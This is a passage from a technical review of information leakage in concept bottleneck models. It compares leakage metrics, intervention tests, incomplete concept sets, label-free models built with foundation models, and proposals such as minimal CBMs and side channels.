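Dividing by H(Y) turns bits into a share of the uncertainty about the label. In the two-coin example with c1 as the only concept, the concept score carries all 0.811 bits of the label's entropy, a share of 1. The true c1 carries 0.311 bits, a share of 0.384. The CTL is the difference, 1 − 0.384 = 0.616. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

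When the difference is negative, the representation is less informative about the label than the true concept is. Parisini and colleagues attribute this to poor concept learning and set the score to zero. But poor learning can also hide leakage, because the formula compares only how much information each carries about the label. Suppose the encoder outputs c2 as its value for c1. Each coin carries 0.311 bits about the label, so the CTL is zero even though the model has learned the wrong concept.

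For two concepts i and j, the interconcept score is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

If both coins are annotated and each concept score reveals both coins, each score has 2 bits of entropy and the scores share all of it, so the first term is 1. The true coins share no information, so the second term is 0 and the ICL is 1.

Interconcept leakage is defined by comparing a concept's representation with another concept's true value, but the ICL formula compares it with the other concept's representation. If the values for "black wings" and "large" both increase in bright photographs, they share information about the lighting and the ICL rises, even if neither value contains information about the other concept. The ICL's normalization is also less reliable than the CTL's. Label entropy is well defined for a fixed list of labels, but the entropy of a continuous score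 can be negative and changes when the score is rescaled, so the ICL is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only for discrete values.

Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities with the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger method. For each data point, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbor using both variables together, then counts how many points lie within that distance on each variable alone. These counts are small when the variables are closely related, because points that are close on one variable are also close on the other. Unrelated variables give larger counts because many points are close on only one of them.

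Makonnen and colleagues measure what the representations add once the true concepts are known:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the representations. Each classifier's average log loss on test data estimates one of the two entropies, and the difference is the estimated leakage. Log loss penalizes a classifier for assigning low probability to the correct label. It is a good estimate only if the probabilities are realistic, so they first correct overconfident or underconfident classifiers with temperature scaling. If the classifier that sees only the true concepts fails to learn how they determine the label, its extra loss can be mistaken for leakage.

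The table shows what each score would be in four versions of the two-coin example, assuming perfect estimates and ideal classifiers. The label is always c1 OR c2.

| Model | OIS | CTL | ICL | I(Y;Ĉ∣C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only c1 is annotated, and its score reveals both coins | 0 | 0.62 | undefined | 0.5 bits |
| Both coins are annotated, and each score reveals both | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
| Only c1 is annotated, but its value is actually c2 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 bits |
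| Only c1 is annotated, its value is correct, and a residual holds c2 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0, or 0.5 bits if Ĉ includes the residual |

The scores disagree in the first three rows, so whether one model leaks more than another depends on the score used. For a hybrid CBM, it also depends on whether the extra activations count as part of the representation. Espinosa Zarlenga counts them, but a CTL computed only on the named concepts excludes them.

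### How well the scores track known leakage and interventions

Makonnen and colleagues also tested their measure on artificial representations. They generated inputs with 500 or 2,500 features, used the first b features to determine the concepts, and let the remaining features leak into the representations and affect the label. As b increases, fewer features can leak, so the estimate should fall. It did in nearly all settings, most reliably when the classifiers were ensembles of decision trees built with XGBoost. Some estimates on the smallest data were negative, although mutual information cannot be. The test checks whether the measure moves in the right direction but doesn't check whether its values are correct. They left tests on real datasets to future work.

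Parisini and colleagues found that CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero for hard CBMs, which should have no leakage. The OIS, however, was above zero on every dataset and about as high as for some clearly leaky models. This may be partly because its calculation squares differences, so random errors in the networks' AUCs do not cancel out. The hand-built pure representations also had a nonzero OIS. The NIS was high for hard CBMs too.

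To show that the scores detect leakage when it is present, Parisini and colleagues used interventions. Their intervention score, S_int, is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor after someone has corrected every concept. It is zero for hard CBMs by construction, apart from training failures. They chose pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy but different S_int:

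| Data | Models | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | soft and logit, both with λ = 5 | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0.00 and 0.30 |
| dSprites | logit with λ = 5 and λ = 0.5 | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0.00 and 0.14 |
| 3dshapes | soft with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0.00 and 0.67 |

Both 3dshapes models appear perfect, but when given the correct concepts, one of them falls 67 percentage points short of what those concepts allow. Concept accuracy therefore can't replace a leakage score. In all three pairs, CTL and ICL ranked the model with the higher S_int as leakier, with little uncertainty. The OIS varied too much when recomputed for the same model to distinguish the two models in a pair.

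The NIS tended to be higher for the model with the lower S_int. This conflicts with a 2023 experiment in which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected random concepts in a soft and a logit CBM trained on dSprites. The corrections raised the accuracy of the soft model and lowered that of the logit model, which had the higher OIS and NIS.

Parisini and colleagues then trained soft and logit CBMs with six to nine values of λ in each of eight dataset settings and correlated the scores with S_int.

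| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tabular, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
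| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than OIS in every setting, and only its correlation was statistically significant in all eight. OIS did slightly better than ICL in three settings, so the claim that both new scores systematically outperform OIS is too strong. CTL was weakest on the skin lesion data, where its correlation with S_int was 0.49, which means it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in S_int.

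These correlations may also overstate how useful the scores are for choosing between similar models. Weak concept supervision increases leakage and makes models respond worse to interventions, so any score that falls as λ rises will correlate with S_int across models trained with very different λ. The tabular pair is better evidence on this point because both models had λ = 5.

### Measuring information in vectors

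CTL and ICL are harder to apply to a CEM, whose label predictor receives a vector for each concept. Estimates of mutual information depend on distances between data points, and in many dimensions even the nearest points are far apart unless the dataset is enormous. This biases the estimates by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. CTL would subtract an estimate for a single yes/no value from one for a vector of 16 numbers, so part of the difference would come from the bias.

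Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and compared only vectors of the same length across models. For each mixed vector, they estimated how much information it contained about the label, the true values of the other concepts, and its own concept, expressing each amount as a share of the relevant entropy.

Label accuracy was higher in CEMs whose vectors carried more information about the label, but it did not track concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision and more frequent corrections during training increased the information that each vector carried about the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues found no setting that both improved concept learning and reduced interconcept leakage. However, CTL and ICL computed on the predicted probabilities fell as supervision increased, as in an ordinary CBM. A developer who checked only the probabilities would therefore conclude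 that leakage was disappearing, even though the vectors that the label predictor uses were gaining information about other concepts.

Without the subtraction, these measurements can't distinguish leakage from information that correlated concepts legitimately share. But such correlations would not explain an increase on the versions of dSprites and 3dshapes with independent concepts.

Another form, which Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage, occurs when a correction selects a vector that is more informative about the label than the one it discards.

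### What a score can show about a model's reasoning

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) computed CTL and ICL for four architectures: a CBM, a CEM, a ProbCBM and an ECBM. The ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. The ECBM is an energy-based model that learns to detect the concepts and predict the label jointly. The models classify drawings of fictional robots into two types, using body parts as concepts. The 12 concepts are incomplete because they cover only six of the ten foot shapes in the test images.

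They also intervened with the model's own answers, setting a concept to "yes" if the model gave it a probability above 0.5 and to "no" otherwise. This changes none of the model's yes/no answers, so any loss of accuracy comes from replacing the representation. The last column shows the change on the robots they intervened on.

| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change with the model's own answers |
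|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so the small gap between CEM and ProbCBM means little. By CTL and ICL, the ECBM is almost free of leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that before any intervention it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept values contain no extra information about the label because the label prediction does not depend on them. A low score is therefore no evidence that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. The same applies to a hybrid CBM whose named concepts are free of leakage but whose label predictor relies on the extra activations.

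A score above zero does not show that the label predictor uses the extra information. The CBM's CTL was 0.052, but its own yes/no answers gave exactly the same accuracy as before. Its label predictor is a logistic regression trained on true yes/no concept values. If the predictor also receives only yes/no values when making predictions, as the model's formal description suggests, it does not receive the extra information in the probabilities.

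Interpreting a leakage score requires knowing which representation the label predictor receives and whether any other path leads from the input to the label. Comparing scores across architectures is less reliable than comparing those of two soft CBMs.

### Interventions as a yardstick

The main evidence that CTL and ICL detect leakage when it is present is that they agree with intervention results. Parisini and colleagues call performance under interventions "the only robust indicator of interpretability in a CBM", but also write that good performance does not rule out leakage. They found CEMs with severe leakage and an S_int close to zero.

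The two-coin model with only c1 annotated has the same property. Once someone corrects c1, the model gets 75% of labels right, the best that c1 alone allows, so S_int is zero even though the CTL is 0.616. S_int compares the corrected model with the best that the annotated concepts allow, so it may not reflect the loss of information that those concepts never contained. Parisini and colleagues computed their correlations on the full concept sets, which determine the label almost completely. Their results do not show how well CTL predicts the effect of interventions when concepts are missing, which is the case Espinosa Zarlenga's argument depends on.

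A model can perform poorly under interventions without leakage, although they also write that poor performance always means leakage has occurred. Suppose an encoder gives a concept the value 0.7 whenever it is true and 0.3 whenever it is false, and the label predictor outputs "raven" only for values between 0.5 and 0.9. The value contains no information beyond whether the concept is true. But when a user replaces 0.7 with 1, the model no longer predicts "raven", because the label predictor was never trained on a 1. In their 2023 experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried to rule out the intervention method as the cause of poor performance by comparing two logit CBMs that differed only in the size of their label predictors. The one with the smaller label predictor lost accuracy under interventions and had higher impurity scores. This makes the intervention method a less likely cause,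 but a smaller label predictor may also respond differently to unfamiliar values.

CTL does not use interventions, so its correlation with S_int is a genuine finding about soft and logit CBMs. But it would be circular to choose CTL as the better measure of leakage because it predicts intervention failures more accurately, and then cite it as evidence that leakage makes interventions fail. That choice already assumes that leakage has this effect, which Espinosa Zarlenga disputes for well-trained models. The hand-built representations avoid this problem because their content is known in advance. Parisini and colleagues checked CTL and ICL against a known answer only for hard CBMs, where the correct score is zero.

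S_int is more direct than CTL for a developer who cares mainly about corrections, but it requires training a separate label predictor on the true concepts for comparison. CTL can give a value for each concept, which may indicate where a correction is risky. In one dSprites model, most of the extra leakage was in some concepts, while others leaked about as much as in the less leaky model.

None of these scores distinguishes extra information that a correction would destroy from extra information it would preserve. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines two quantities that address this for hybrid CBMs. The sufficiency discrepancy is zero when the residual holds all the label information that the annotated concepts lack. The localization discrepancy measures how much information about a named concept lies outside that concept's own value.

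## Accuracy tests with missing concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that concept-based models need some leakage has three premises:

1. Real datasets usually lack some of the concepts that the label depends on.
2. Users will not accept a large loss of accuracy, even for a more interpretable model.
3. A label predictor that sees only the true concepts cannot use label information that those concepts lack.

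If all three are true, a concept-based model that people are willing to use must get some label information from outside the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga counts any such information as leakage, even if it is in a channel separate from the concepts.

### The limit set by the true concepts

The claim about what a label predictor can do with true concepts follows from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory. It says that no calculation can produce more information about something than its input contained. If someone guesses a bird's species from a list of its attributes alone, nothing they do with the list can tell them more about the species than the list does. For any function f of the true concepts,

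I(Y; f(C)) ≤ I(Y;C) = I(Y;C,X) − I(Y;X|C)

Here I(Y;C,X) is the information that the concepts and the photograph together give about the label, and I(Y;X|C) measures how incomplete the concept set is. In the two-coin example with only c1 annotated, a label predictor can get at most 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the label from the true c1.

A working CBM computes its concept values from the photograph, so they can carry label information beyond this limit. Any such information must be leakage by Makonnen and colleagues' definition.

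The limit is in bits, and losing information does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose the annotated concepts make it 70% likely that a bird is a raven, and a missing concept would change this to either 55% or 85%. The missing concept carries information about the species, but the best guess is "raven" either way, so leaving it out does not reduce accuracy. How much accuracy a model loses when real concepts are missing can only be determined by experiment.

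### How much accuracy is lost

Parisini and colleagues trained label predictors on true concepts, and the results show the limit on accuracy when concepts are missing. On CUB, accuracy fell from 100% with all 112 concepts to 83.6% with 22. On the skin lesion data, HAM10K, it fell from 99.9% with all 18 concepts to 84.0% with 10. Each CUB species has one fixed concept profile, so the 83.6% reflects how many species the 22 concepts distinguish. If the label predictor was close to ideal, the 200 species have about 167 different profiles, and the predictor can do no better than chance among species that share a profile.

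Parisini and colleagues also found that leaky models can avoid this loss. Soft CBMs trained with weak concept supervision had about the same label accuracy on the reduced concept sets as on the full sets. With strong concept supervision, which reduces leakage, accuracy fell when concepts were removed. Espinosa Zarlenga reports a similar pattern for soft CBMs on CUB, where removing concepts hurt the independent CBM more than models that allow more task leakage.

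However, missing concepts may explain only part of the accuracy gap between leaky and non-leaky models. With 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent CBM identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a hybrid CBM. Parisini and colleagues appear to have used the same 22 concepts, and a label predictor given only the true values of those concepts reached 83.6%, more than even the hybrid CBM achieved.

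The independent CBM was 36 points below that limit, most likely because it predicted some concepts wrongly. Missing concepts cannot explain the gap, because the limit already accounts for them. With 112 concepts, the model may still identify the right species after getting several wrong, but with 22 it can tolerate fewer errors. The independent CBM also had a linear label predictor, while Parisini and colleagues used a small neural network. Some of the hybrid CBM's advantage may therefore come from extra activations that compensate for badly predicted concepts. The accuracy figures alone do not show how much of the advantage comes from information that the 22 concepts lack.

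CUB's concept labels are a further problem. The labels used in training are assigned to each species by majority vote. Saralajew and Pastor (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared them with the original annotations of each photograph and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Classifiers trained on the original annotations reached only about 37% species accuracy, so the 112 concepts determine the species only because of the majority vote. Saralajew and Pastor warn against reading too much into differences in accuracy on CUB.

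### Accuracy that survives the loss of most concepts

In the paper that introduced CEMs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained several kinds of model on random subsets of CUB's 112 concepts. Removing concepts only mildly affected the label accuracy of CEMs and hybrid CBMs, but it affected CBMs that pass on yes/no values or probabilities more. They presented this as an advantage of CEMs and hybrid CBMs, because developers could pay for far fewer annotations.

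Parisini and colleagues cite the same experiment against CEMs. They describe accuracy as essentially unchanged with up to 90% of the concepts removed, and take this as a sign that CEMs owe their success to leakage. If a model identifies birds equally well with 11 concepts and with 112, the other 101 concepts contribute little to its accuracy.

In this experiment, a model would keep its accuracy as concepts are removed if it used every concept it still had and took only the remaining information from the photograph. It would also keep its accuracy if it ignored its concepts and classified the photograph directly. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the concept values and see whether the label prediction changes.

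### Concept sets from foundation models

Some tasks have complete concept sets. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses hospital records to predict an early warning score, which runs from 0 to 15 and rises as a patient's vital signs become more abnormal. For example, severe hypotension adds 3 points and a mild fever adds 1. The 22 concepts describe the findings used to calculate the score, so they determine it completely. Few tasks have labels with such an explicit rule. For the others, Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that concept sets are typically incomplete is plausible.

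If concept sets are incomplete mainly because annotation is expensive, foundation models (large networks trained on broad data for many uses) might solve the problem. A language model can list features that distinguish the classes, and a vision-language model, which relates images to text, can then score every photograph for every feature. Developers call models built this way label-free CBMs because nobody has to annotate the concepts by hand.

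Espinosa Zarlenga replies that label-free CBMs still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in their developers' own tests, and infers that the concept sets lack information present in the images. But the lower accuracy could also come from wrong concept scores or too simple a label predictor. A stronger objection is that the method requires concepts people can put into words and a foundation model that works well in the domain, which specialized tasks may not have.

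*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of the concepts on three datasets: CUB, CelebA (photographs of celebrities, with gender as the label) and Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes, where the model must detect a red pill-shaped object). It gave every model the same list of concepts that human annotators had used, so that it could check the results against known answers.

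The quality of the annotations depended heavily on the dataset. On CUB, the object detector Grounding DINO had an average precision of 97% and an average recall of 90%, so it made few false detections and missed few concepts. On Shapes3d, no foundation model had a precision above 32%. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too different from the foundation models' training data.

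They then compared CBMs trained on human annotations with several label-free designs, two of which appear below. One is trained on similarity scores from CLIP, a 2021 vision-language model, and the other on detections from Grounding DINO. The F1 score measures label accuracy, balancing false alarms against misses. The leakage score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better simple classifiers predict the label from learned concepts than from true ones. It is averaged over sets of concepts that start with those least related to the label.

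| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Human annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3d | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Human annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Human annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
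| CUB | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The CLIP-based model predicted labels about as well as the human-annotated CBM on all three datasets, but its concepts were much less accurate. A user who read its concepts as an explanation would often be misinformed, even when the label was right. The exact AUC values are puzzling, because an average of 0.25 is well below chance and would mean that the concept predictions tend to be reversed. The ranking of the models is probably more trustworthy than the values.

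The near-zero leakage scores on CUB are weak evidence that these models do not leak. The score detects leakage only when learned concepts predict the label better than true ones, and CUB's true concepts are unusually informative because the species determines them. A concept value that has come to mean something else would not raise the score unless it was more informative than the true concept. Debole and colleagues also caution that the score tends to be low for models that predict labels badly. For the same reason, the rank correlation of 0.64 they found between label F1 and leakage is only partly evidence that leakage raises accuracy.

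These results do not show whether foundation models can close the accuracy gap with opaque networks, because the comparison includes no opaque network and the concept list was fixed. The original versions of these label-free designs used much longer lists for CUB: 370 concepts for the CLIP-based model in the table and 723 for the one based on Grounding DINO. Debole and colleagues suggest that longer lists let the bottleneck hold more information about the label.

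But a longer list of concepts can raise accuracy without explaining anything. In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a hundred meaningless yes/no concepts were enough to predict with 78% accuracy whether a digit was odd or even. The generated lists for CUB include "A Mohs hardness of 10", which is irrelevant to birds, and "Loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show. Better foundation models may produce better lists and annotations, but Debole and colleagues left larger models for future work because of the computing power they need.

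Label-free CBMs are also subject to leakage. Parisini and colleagues point out that developers commonly train the label predictor on continuous concept scores, as in an ordinary sequential CBM. The scores can therefore carry extra information about the image.

### How much accuracy users would give up

Espinosa Zarlenga treats it as a weak assumption that people strongly dislike losing accuracy, even in exchange for interpretability, and cites two user studies. One is *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in artificial intelligence* (2022).

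Public attitudes are limited evidence about what a doctor should use. Havasi and colleagues distinguish applications where accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough from those where the operator must know every concept behind a prediction. The size of the accuracy loss matters too. Few people would choose a bird classifier that is right 48% of the time over one that is right 73%, but a hospital might give up two or three percentage points for a model that its staff can check. The assumption is reasonable for many uses, but not all.

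### Ways to fill the gap

The most direct remedy for a missing concept is to annotate it. Annotation adds information about the label in a form that users can read and correct. It is also the only remedy that everyone in the debate would accept as free of leakage, provided the model passes on yes/no values. But annotation is often too expensive, and it requires someone to know which concept is missing.

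Developers can also predict the existing concepts better. An ordinary CBM predicts each concept separately, so it can give high probabilities to both "fur" and "scales", although no animal in the data has both. The autoregressive predictor of Havasi and colleagues predicts concepts one at a time and takes the earlier ones into account. They tested it on the complete 112-concept version of CUB, in hard CBMs:

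| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard CBM | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard CBM with autoregressive predictor | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model came within one point of the leaky soft CBM in accuracy. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the hard models had a more flexible label predictor, but it suggests that part of the accuracy people attribute to leakage can be achieved without it. The autoregressive model cannot supply information that the concepts lack, so Havasi and colleagues added a side channel for incomplete concept sets.

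The side channel consists of unnamed yes/no values, 100 of them for CUB, which the model learns to predict from the photograph and passes to the label predictor along with the named concepts. When Havasi and colleagues removed some of the named concepts, the side channel raised the hard CBM's accuracy to about that of a soft joint CBM. They concluded that the side channel holds precisely the information that the soft CBM leaks. Equal accuracy is consistent with this, but two models can be equally accurate without using the same information. A model with both changes also took more than five times as long to train on CUB as a soft CBM.

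Users can switch off the side channel. A small additional network then estimates the channel's values from the named concepts alone, so the label predictor receives no other information from the photograph. In the experiments, this lowered accuracy to that of a hard CBM without a side channel.

Comparing the two modes also estimates how complete the concept set is. Havasi and colleagues define completeness as I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), the share of the available label information that the concepts hold. In the two-coin example, it is 0.311/0.811, or 38%. Any information in the photograph that the side channel misses makes the concepts look more complete than they are.

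A concept set that is complete by this measure can still benefit from more concepts. On CUB, adding concepts kept improving the accuracy of labels predicted from true concepts after the completeness score had reached 1. Havasi and colleagues explain that some concepts, such as the color of a belly that is out of view, provide information about the species that the photograph does not. A model cannot predict such a concept from the image, but a person who knows the answer can supply it.

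A post-hoc CBM builds a concept bottleneck on top of an opaque network that has already been trained. Its residual version adds a channel that carries further information from that network to the label predictor. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, this raises accuracy when concepts are missing but also increases leakage. A user could inspect this extra information separately or switch it off, as in a hybrid CBM but not in a CEM.

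### Whether to use a concept-based model at all

Parisini and colleagues recommend that, before building a concept-based model, developers train label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one and moving on to more complex ones. If none is accurate enough, the concept set is probably incomplete. If no further annotations are available, they advise developers to conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based approach with that dataset.

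The test is easy to run and would have revealed the 16-point losses on CUB and HAM10K in advance. Parisini and colleagues soften the recommendation, however, by listing CEMs and side channels as possible solutions and accepting that some leakage in soft CBMs may be tolerable, depending on the use. They warn that a model may rely so heavily on its side channel that it amounts to an ordinary classifier, and that nobody has yet developed a general way to interpret such channels safely in high-risk settings.

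Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage can offer at best the same partial explanation as a leaky one, with much lower accuracy. But the two explanations are partial in different ways. The model without leakage ignores the missing factors, so its concepts still account for its prediction, even if that prediction is often wrong. The leaky model may use the missing factors, and then its concepts account for only part of its prediction.

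### When a side channel counts as leakage

Whether a model needs leakage to exceed the accuracy limit set by its true concepts depends on how leakage is defined. Havasi and colleagues present the side channel as a remedy for leakage, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga classifies such channels as a form of it. If every route for extra information counts as leakage, the claim that leakage is necessary is close to true by definition, because a model can exceed the limit only with extra information. If a separate channel does not count, the claim is false, because a hard CBM with a side channel can also exceed the limit.

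The practical disagreement is therefore about where a model stores the extra information and whether its users know about it. In the cancer example of Parisini and colleagues, the biopsy concepts do not reveal whether the cancer has spread. A soft CBM might encode evidence of spread in its probability for a high tumor grade, and a doctor would then misread the grade. A CBM with a side channel could keep that evidence out of the grade probability and show two recommendations, one based only on the named concepts and one that also uses the side channel. If the two differed, the doctor would know that the model was relying on something the concepts do not describe, and could order a scan.

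## Formal arguments about when leakage does harm

If a model needs information from outside its concepts, its users need to know whether corrections will still work. Experiments can show this only for the models tested, so some researchers have looked for general answers in definitions and proofs. The formal argument against leakage starts from a gap in the training objective of CBMs, while the argument for it relies on two conditions meant to make leakage harmless.

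### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar and colleagues borrow two terms from statistics. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information the input contains about that concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. The concept loss of a CBM rewards sufficiency but not minimality, so they argue that CBMs never had a real bottleneck.

In the two-coin example, the scores 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 are sufficient for c1, because anyone who sees the score knows c1. They are not minimal, because they also reveal c2. Minimal scores would have one value whenever c1 is 0 and another whenever it is 1. In symbols, minimality requires that

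I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ) = 0

In other words, the photograph gives someone who knows the true concept no further information about the representation. For the four scores above, this quantity is 1 bit. Minimality rules out both forms of leakage, because a representation that depends on the photograph only through "black wings" can't contain more information about the species or the beak than "black wings" does.

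The argument shows that ordinary training permits leakage, but it does not show that leakage makes corrections harmful. Almudévar and colleagues support that claim with the further point that overwriting a score also overwrites anything else stored in it.

Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a third term to the loss. It is based on the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to a chosen quantity. For yes/no concepts, each concept gets two target values, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. During training, the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, and the new term penalizes the squared distance between the score and its target:

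L_Y + β Σ L_C + γ Σ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)², where tᵢ is 3 or −3

If every black-winged bird scores 3, the score can't distinguish one black-winged bird from another. If their scores differ slightly, the noise hides the differences. The extra information, in nats, is at most half the squared distance between the noise-free score and its target, averaged over the data. If every noise-free score is 0.5 from its target, the encoder can leak at most 0.125 nats (about 0.18 bits) per concept.

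Users can also use the targets to choose what value to enter when they correct a concept. In a logit CBM, they usually enter a percentile of the training scores. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the standard justification for this, which inverts the sigmoid function to turn a probability into a score, violates Bayes' rule. The scores that large birds typically get depend on how common each score is in the data, which the sigmoid doesn't account for.

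An encoder that makes mistakes cannot achieve exact minimality. If it gives some black-winged birds a score near −3, then the scores of black-winged birds depend on the photograph, which the definition rules out. The encoder comes closest to minimality on concepts it rarely gets wrong, and those don't need correcting.

### The cost of a real bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues expected the minimal CBM to be less accurate when concepts are missing, and tested this on five datasets. These include MPI3D and Shapes3D, two synthetic image datasets that vary a few factors, such as an object's color and size, in a controlled way. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. For each dataset, the researchers left out some concepts that help determine the label. The table shows label accuracy for an ordinary CBM and for minimal CBMs with three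 values of γ.

| Dataset | CBM | Minimal CBM, low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy hardly changed. On CUB, for example, it fell from 96.3% to 95.8% at high γ. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of label accuracy should not count against the method, because it shows that predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. This argument is reasonable if a three-point loss makes the concept values represent only their concepts. It is harder to accept on MPI3D, where the classifier goes from nearly perfect to wrong three times out of four.

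The Shapes3D results also show that leakage is hard to rule out. The label is the shape of an object, and the omitted concepts are the colors of the floor and the wall. At low γ, the representation removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about these colors, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary CBM, so leakage seemed to have almost disappeared. But the model still identified every shape, while a CBM that passes on yes/no values got only 29.7% right, so nearly all the missing label information must still have been getting through. The leakage measure did not detect this because it is calculated for each color separately, and a representation can reveal the shape without revealing much about either color.

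On CIFAR-10 and CUB, where concepts are informative about the label, minimal CBMs responded better to corrections than ordinary CBMs, which sometimes got worse after several corrections. Even so, Almudévar and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, which is to add a variable that holds the label information the concepts lack while keeping the concept scores minimal. This would be close to a hybrid CBM with leakage-free concept values, and would also satisfy much of what Espinosa Zarlenga asks for.

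### Alignment with human concepts

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues treat interpretability as alignment between the concepts a model has learned and the concepts people have in mind. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability using a translation τ from the model's terms into the user's. If m is the model and h is the user's own way of reasoning, the model is interpretable to that user when, for every input x,

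τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

A model is interpretable if the user gets the same result by running the model and translating its answer as by translating the input and working out the answer independently. If this holds only for some inputs, the model is partially interpretable, so interpretability is a matter of degree.

Nobody could check this for every image, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. With concepts, people can check combinations of concept values instead, which is a smaller task. This works only if the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label, meaning I(Y;X|C) = 0.

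Barbiero and colleagues use the term "task leakage" when that quantity is above zero, although other papers would call this an incomplete concept set. Task leakage is a property of the data, not of a model's representations. They accept that a model may use the additional information to predict accurately, as long as this use is well controlled. They reject interconcept leakage because they consider it always bad for alignment.

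They do not prove this last claim, and their example doesn't isolate leakage. In the example, changing an image changes the concept "edible" but not "red". An accurate encoder would do the same if someone replaced a red apple with a red ball.

Alignment can also fail without any leakage, so removing leakage is not enough to make a model's concepts mean what people think they mean. In another of their examples, a model judges whether a digit is even, but its concepts for "zero" and "one" have swapped meanings. If the images show only these two digits and the label predictor has learned the swap, every label is correct and the concept values carry no extra information, but a user who reads those values will misidentify every digit.

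### Two conditions for benign leakage

The definition that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed in 2026 contains no general ban on interconcept leakage. It assumes that the representation of each concept has two parts, Ĉᵢ = (C̄ᵢ, Rᵢ). An intervention on the concept changes C̄ᵢ and leaves the residual Rᵢ as it is. R stands for all the residuals together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

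- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)
- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ) for every concept i

Sufficiency in this sense requires the residual to hold the label information that the annotated concepts lack. If two species differ only in an eye-ring that nobody annotated, the residual has to encode the eye-ring. Almudévar and colleagues instead use the word for the relation between a representation and its own concept.

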